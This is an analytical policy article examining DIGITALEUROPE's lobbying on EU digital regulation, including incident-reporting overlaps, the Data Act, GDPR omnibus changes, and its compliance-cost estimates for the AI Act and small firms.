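DIGITALEUROPE seems to want more than extra time. It opposed the Commission's proposal to extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours, because 72 hours is the one deadline that companies already treat as a common standard.

The Commission's data and cyber omnibus would create a single entry point for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and three other laws, and would excuse a company from reporting under NIS2 what it has already reported under the CRA. For the lift maker, that could remove up to three of the eight reports. Some governments fear that a central store of incident reports would attract hackers. DIGITALEUROPE shares the worry and asks for more money for ENISA.

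Graux and colleagues independently support the association on reporting. They conclude that companies may have to report the same incident two or three times on different timetables, and that the AI Act should have dealt with its overlap with NIS2 more directly. But merging laws will not remove every reporting burden. DIGITALEUROPE gives the example of a Dutch bank subject to five cybersecurity frameworks, but its most striking figure, up to 16 notifications for one major incident, comes from a single law, the financial sector's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

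### The Data Act

DIGITALEUROPE's one real claim of overlap involving the Data Act is that Article 32 overlaps with the GDPR's existing restrictions on transfers of personal data. Article 32 requires cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU against unlawful access by foreign governments, so as written the two rules cover different data. But DIGITALEUROPE argues that the cases lawmakers had in mind, such as demands under the US CLOUD Act, almost always involve personal data, and it cites a study for the Commission that described this as the typical scenario.

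That is plausible for emails and customer records, where a provider may well do the same legal analysis twice, but less so for a chipmaker's production data or a wind farm's readings. If lawmakers deleted Article 32, as DIGITALEUROPE asks, such data would lose its protection under the Data Act. They could avoid this by exempting only files the GDPR already covers.

The association's main demand, that data sharing be "voluntary by default", is much larger. At present, users can require a manufacturer to send their product's data to someone else, such as an independent repairer. Under DIGITALEUROPE's plan, manufacturers would choose whether to join, and industry would write codes of conduct for the Commission to recognise. DIGITALEUROPE argues that lawmakers assumed, without testing it, that companies hoard data, and points out that a study behind the Act reported having too few cases to quantify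 the problem properly. It also says that sharing grows where both sides gain, citing Catena-X, a car industry data network.

This is a policy disagreement that would be the same without the AI Act. Catena-X also doesn't fully support DIGITALEUROPE's case, because its participants share data under contracts they negotiated. A farmer who wants a local mechanic to see a tractor's data has little to offer the manufacturer in return. The user's enforceable right was central to the political balance that DIGITALEUROPE says a voluntary law would preserve. DIGITALEUROPE's request to exempt software and platform services from the rules on switching cloud providers is likewise an argument for fewer duties, whatever other laws apply.

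Where the Data Act and the AI Act do overlap, their obligations mostly add to each other, but Graux and colleagues find some friction. A company that switches cloud provider can take its data with it but may lose the continuous logs that the AI Act requires. Authorities could also demand the same dataset under both laws on different conditions, and no rule says which request takes priority. Graux and colleagues call for closer cooperation between authorities and clearer guidance, but do not propose making access voluntary.

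### The GDPR and the data and cyber omnibus

DIGITALEUROPE is much less critical of the GDPR than of the Data Act. In June 2025 it opposed reopening the GDPR's core provisions, and in February 2026 it called the law "a fit-for-purpose framework". These positions are hard to reconcile with its campaign site, where it includes privacy rules among those it says drive investment out of Europe.

DIGITALEUROPE says the Commission's GDPR amendments would make the law more predictable without changing its guarantees. It has a fair case on one of them, in which the Commission wanted to specify that data counts as personal only for an organisation that has realistic means of identifying the person. DIGITALEUROPE cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in support. Another amendment would confirm that companies can develop AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", which allows them to use personal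 data without consent unless people's rights outweigh the companies' reasons for using it.

The amendment on access requests is harder to call a clarification. DIGITALEUROPE welcomes it because companies could refuse "fishing expeditions", especially before a lawsuit. But workers use access requests to find out how an employer has treated them. In November 2026, Muna Turki reported on the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A driver's request for data before suing could look much like a fishing expedition.

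National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments rejected the new definition of personal data, kept the existing one and added standards for pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. The position also includes a new approach to incident reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

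Rudl criticised the governments' position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), writing that it protects trade secrets while weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. Berjon had argued in September, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, that only a few of the Commission's data provisions achieve real simplification and that more of them would work against the Commission's own aims.

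The Parliament is also divided. In its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the privacy parts of the proposal, and ranked the members by their positions. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November mentions votes on two other simplification packages but not on this one. As of early December 2026, the data and cyber omnibus is not law, and companies still have to report incidents separately under each act.

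## What compliance costs small firms, and how much DIGITALEUROPE wants cut

In its 2025 Executive Brief, DIGITALEUROPE estimates the yearly cost of three groups of EU digital rules. The estimates total almost €64 billion.

| Rules | Yearly cost | Share of total | Source DIGITALEUROPE cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA and NIS2 | €60.2 billion | 94% | Frontier Economics, a consultancy, and a 2022 Commission staff document |
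| AI Act | €3.3 billion | 5% | A 2021 study for the Commission |
| Data Act, sharing duties | €235 million | 0.4% | A 2022 Commission staff document |

By DIGITALEUROPE's own figures, cybersecurity accounts for nearly all the compliance costs. The AI Act accounts for about 5%, and the data-sharing duties that the association wants to make voluntary account for almost nothing. The cybersecurity figure is also a poor guide to what the smallest firms spend, because NIS2 exempts most companies with fewer than 50 employees. One of the brief's two examples of NIS2 costs is an IT consultancy with about 2,300 staff, which has a seven-person compliance team and pays €100,000 a year for outside audits.

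Much of the total is a forecast. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, wrote in March that complying with the AI Act "costs" €3.3 billion a year, but no company had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements yet. The CRA's main duties don't start until December 2027 either.

The AI figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They estimated how much staff time companies would need to meet five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness, then projected the cost across the market. They finished in April 2021, three years before lawmakers adopted the Act, and assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15%, which would put the yearly cost between about €1.7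 billion and €5 billion.

DIGITALEUROPE also surveyed 109 of its members in October 2024 and reports that their legal and compliance costs had risen by 13% in five years. (Bonefeld-Dahl later gave the 13% as the rise over six years.) Consumer prices in the EU rose by more than 20% over those five years, so unless the members adjusted for inflation, their compliance costs fell in real terms. Few of the association's direct members are small firms, so the survey is also a poor guide to small firms' costs.

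### The €31 billion headline

The €31 billion in the title of Bonefeld-Dahl's article does not appear in her text. Magazine editors often write the headlines, so she may not have chosen it. The figure almost certainly comes from Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a report for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF. It is a five-year total. At €3.3 billion a year, five years would cost €16.5 billion, about half as much.

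Mueller based his estimate on work by Renda and colleagues, whose institute, the Brussels think tank CEPS, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). CEPS explained that he had apparently multiplied its 17% compliance cost estimate by all the AI investment expected up to 2025, although the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The full 17% also applies only to a company that does none of the required work already, and most companies test their products for accuracy whether or not a law requires it. CEPS concluded that the result "grossly exaggerates the cost of the AI Act".

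Mueller stood by his figures, telling Tech Monitor that the 10% assumption was arbitrary and that the sectors the draft Act treated as high-risk made up as much as 35% of the European economy. He was right that nobody had measured the 10%. But the Act covers only particular uses within a sector, such as software that grades students, so 35% is much too high.

DIGITALEUROPE's own €3.3 billion figure also needs more explanation. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* estimates that the yearly cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025. A tenth of that is €1.1 billion, so the €3.3 billion must include other costs or assume a larger market, but the brief doesn't specify which.

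In May 2026, almost five years after the CEPS correction, DIGITALEUROPE still cited Mueller's report for a projected fall of nearly 20% in AI investment. The claim that compliance could take up to 40% of a small firm's profits probably also comes from Mueller. His example was a business with €10 million in turnover and about €1 million in profit that spends €400,000 of that profit on compliance.

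### A firm of fifty people

Bonefeld-Dahl's example is a company with 50 workers that makes an AI tool for a product covered by Annex I. She puts its initial compliance costs at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which dozens of other associations signed, gives nearly the same figures and equates the €600,000 with 30–40% of profit. That implies a healthy firm with an annual profit of €1.5–2 million, while many start-ups make no profit.

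The statement attributes the lower figure, €319,000, to the Commission's impact assessment. That figure is near the top of the range in the supporting study, in which CEPS and its partners estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Such a system consists of documented procedures for designing, testing and changing a product. A company that already has one avoids most of the set-up cost, and later products cost less. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of the official assessment because most AI makers already had such a system.

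Companies like the one in Bonefeld-Dahl's example are among the least likely to have to build such a system from scratch. Medical device makers, for instance, already need one under the MDR. This is a problem for DIGITALEUROPE's argument, because the more of the work sectoral law already requires, the less of the €319,000 can be a new cost. A start-up selling recruitment software is more likely to face the full cost, but its product falls under Annex III, so moving products between the two halves of Annex I would not help it.

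Companies' own accounts suggest that the overlap is large. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. N26, a Berlin online bank, put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules at about 90%. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, thought human oversight was the only really new element. Both still feared having to document the same work twice, which costs money, but much less than building a system from scratch.

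The €600,000 is harder to defend. DIGITALEUROPE attributes it to Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, who interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and 4,000 employees. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, an AI testing company. The study contains no figure of €600,000. Bonefeld-Dahl's footnote reaches it by adding three amounts:

- about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, which the study calls a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees;
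- more than €200,000 for certification, the estimate of one medical technology company;
- €300,000 a year, the top of the range that legal technology companies reported.

These amounts are what different firms in different industries expect to pay. Two of the three recur every year, so they are not initial costs, and the legal technology firms' total probably already includes their compliance staff. The joint statement, published a day earlier, explains the same €600,000 differently, listing staff, certification and 10–20% of managers' time. These add up to €600,000 only if the €319,000 is included. But according to a passage that Mueller quoted to Tech Monitor, the 2021 range already covered the conformity assessment, so including the €319,000 counts certification twice.

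DIGITALEUROPE's estimate looks more reasonable over three years. It comes to between €619,000 and €900,000, about what a legal technology firm paying €200,000–300,000 a year would spend. The CEPS figures give roughly €336,000 to €473,000 for a firm that needs a new quality system. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* says SME costs start at about €200,000 a year, but it counts the same 35 or so standards as Kilian and colleagues and probably relies on their interviews. All these estimates were made before the standards were ready, so nobody could yet know what the work would involve.

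If every affected company paid €600,000, a total bill of €3.3 billion would mean that 5,500 companies were affected. Bonefeld-Dahl mentions 2.2 million European manufacturers in the same article, so hardly any of them can be facing this cost.

DIGITALEUROPE said a typical small firm could save the same €600,000 when machinery moved to Section B. But Kilian and colleagues do not attribute any of the three amounts to a machine builder or describe them as duplicate costs. The move mostly postpones the cost until the Commission adds the AI requirements to machinery law. A machine builder will save permanently only on repeated work that the new rules leave out, and nobody can estimate that saving until the Commission has drafted the rules.

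### Why small firms pay more, and what help they get

Even the lower estimates support the claim that small firms carry a heavier burden, because most of the cost is fixed. A €330,000 quality system would cost a company with €10 million in sales and one AI product 3.3% of its annual turnover. A manufacturer with €1 billion in sales and twenty AI products would spend 0.03% of its turnover on the same system, or €16,500 per product. In practice, a large company's system costs more, but far less than a hundred times as much.

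Small firms also lack staff. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana Technologies, told Hacker and colleagues that a start-up making high-risk products has to hire a regulatory officer on day one, along with its chief technology officer. Other interviewees said customers prefer large suppliers because they assume those firms will comply, so a small firm could lose sales even if it meets every requirement. However, the head of research at Empion, which makes AI for recruitment, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and saw documentation as part of good engineering, although she thought full compliance virtually impossible for smaller companies.

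Kilian and colleagues found that experience matters as well as size. Health companies familiar with the MDR were more confident than education companies that had never worked with technical standards. Few of the smaller firms helped write the standards, and several thought the process favoured large corporations.

The AI Act gives small firms some help. PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* lists free access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under an authority's supervision, along with simpler documentation, lower assessment fees and helplines. Small firms also face lower maximum fines. For breaching the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for larger companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. An SME with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000.

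In the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed extending several of these concessions to firms with up to 750 employees and letting all SMEs use a simplified quality system that the 2024 Act reserved for the smallest firms. The most valuable relief so far is probably the postponement of the high-risk duties, though large companies benefit from that too.

None of this waives the core requirements, and Hacker and colleagues think lawmakers should not waive them. They argue that a discriminatory hiring tool does the same damage whether its maker has 20 employees or 20,000. They would rather give small firms templates, shared testing tools and vouchers for conformity assessments. They also favour moving the Section A laws to Section B, but with a safeguard that DIGITALEUROPE did not propose, under which any sector without updated rules by 2 August 2028 would automatically return to Section A.

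The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, is mainly worried about timing. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, its secretary general, Toffaletti (2025), called the Act's goals "worthy of support" but pointed out that only 15 of 45 planned standards had appeared by October 2025. Only eight member states had clearly designated their supervisory authorities, and in May only Spain had a sandbox ready. He asked for enforcement against SMEs to start at least six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were in place. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a 12-month wait after each standard, for companies of every size. Toffaletti also urged lawmakers to resist "pressure from powerful incumbents", so he evidently thinks large and small technology firms have different interests.

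### Draghi and the 50% cut

DIGITALEUROPE wants burdens on European industry cut by 50%, "in line with Draghi's recommendations". Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on European competitiveness for the Commission in 2024. He counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states, and complained that countries apply the GDPR inconsistently. DIGITALEUROPE cites him for the claim that this inconsistency costs small technology firms 15% of their profits. Draghi also criticised laws that dictate business practices in advance, and gave the AI Act's extra duties for the largest general-purpose models as an example.

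Draghi proposed smaller cuts to reporting obligations than DIGITALEUROPE suggests. He wanted the EU to carry out the 25% cut that the Commission had already announced, and to cut up to 50% for SMEs. DIGITALEUROPE applies his upper limit for SMEs to the whole of industry, including Siemens and SAP. The Commission's own targets, at least 25% for large companies and 35% for SMEs by 2029, are much closer to his proposal, though less generous to SMEs.

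The Commission's targets also concern reporting obligations, which are only part of compliance costs. Renda and colleagues distinguished this administrative burden from the cost of substantive work, such as testing a system or improving its data. A company could file half as many reports and still have to do all that work. According to a post on the Commission's Futurium forum, the digital simplification package should save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. That total, spread over several years, is less than a tenth of what DIGITALEUROPE says companies spend on digital rules in a single year.

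DIGITALEUROPE's broadest figure, €500 billion a year for complying with regulation across the EU economy, is the least useful, because the association produced it by scaling a 2014 estimate up to the size of today's economy. The joint statement presents the result as a sign that compliance costs "have grown substantially", but the growth comes from the scaling.

### What the estimates leave out

In 2021 a Commission spokesperson objected that Mueller had counted the costs of the AI Act and ignored its benefits, such as legal certainty and public trust. Mueller answered that there was no evidence that distrust was holding back European AI companies. When the Commission argued that good companies already test for accuracy, he replied that this undermined the case for a law. The spokesperson answered that people's safety and rights cannot depend on the goodwill of companies. That is a good reason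 to have a law, but it doesn't measure how much harm this one will prevent.

Benefits are easier to estimate in cybersecurity, where the costs are also highest. The Commission's 2022 impact assessment for the CRA, one of the two sources behind the €60.2 billion, also estimated that the law could save companies €180–290 billion a year in losses from security incidents, but DIGITALEUROPE's brief gives only the costs. The Commission proposed the law, so its forecast deserves as much suspicion as a lobby's estimate of the costs.

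The cost estimates can also be too low, because they omit products that companies never make. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night when animals set off the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but dropped the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. Even Mueller's €31 billion estimate excludes such losses. But a camera that mistakes a person for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running, and machinery law would require an outside check of the camera even without the AI Act.
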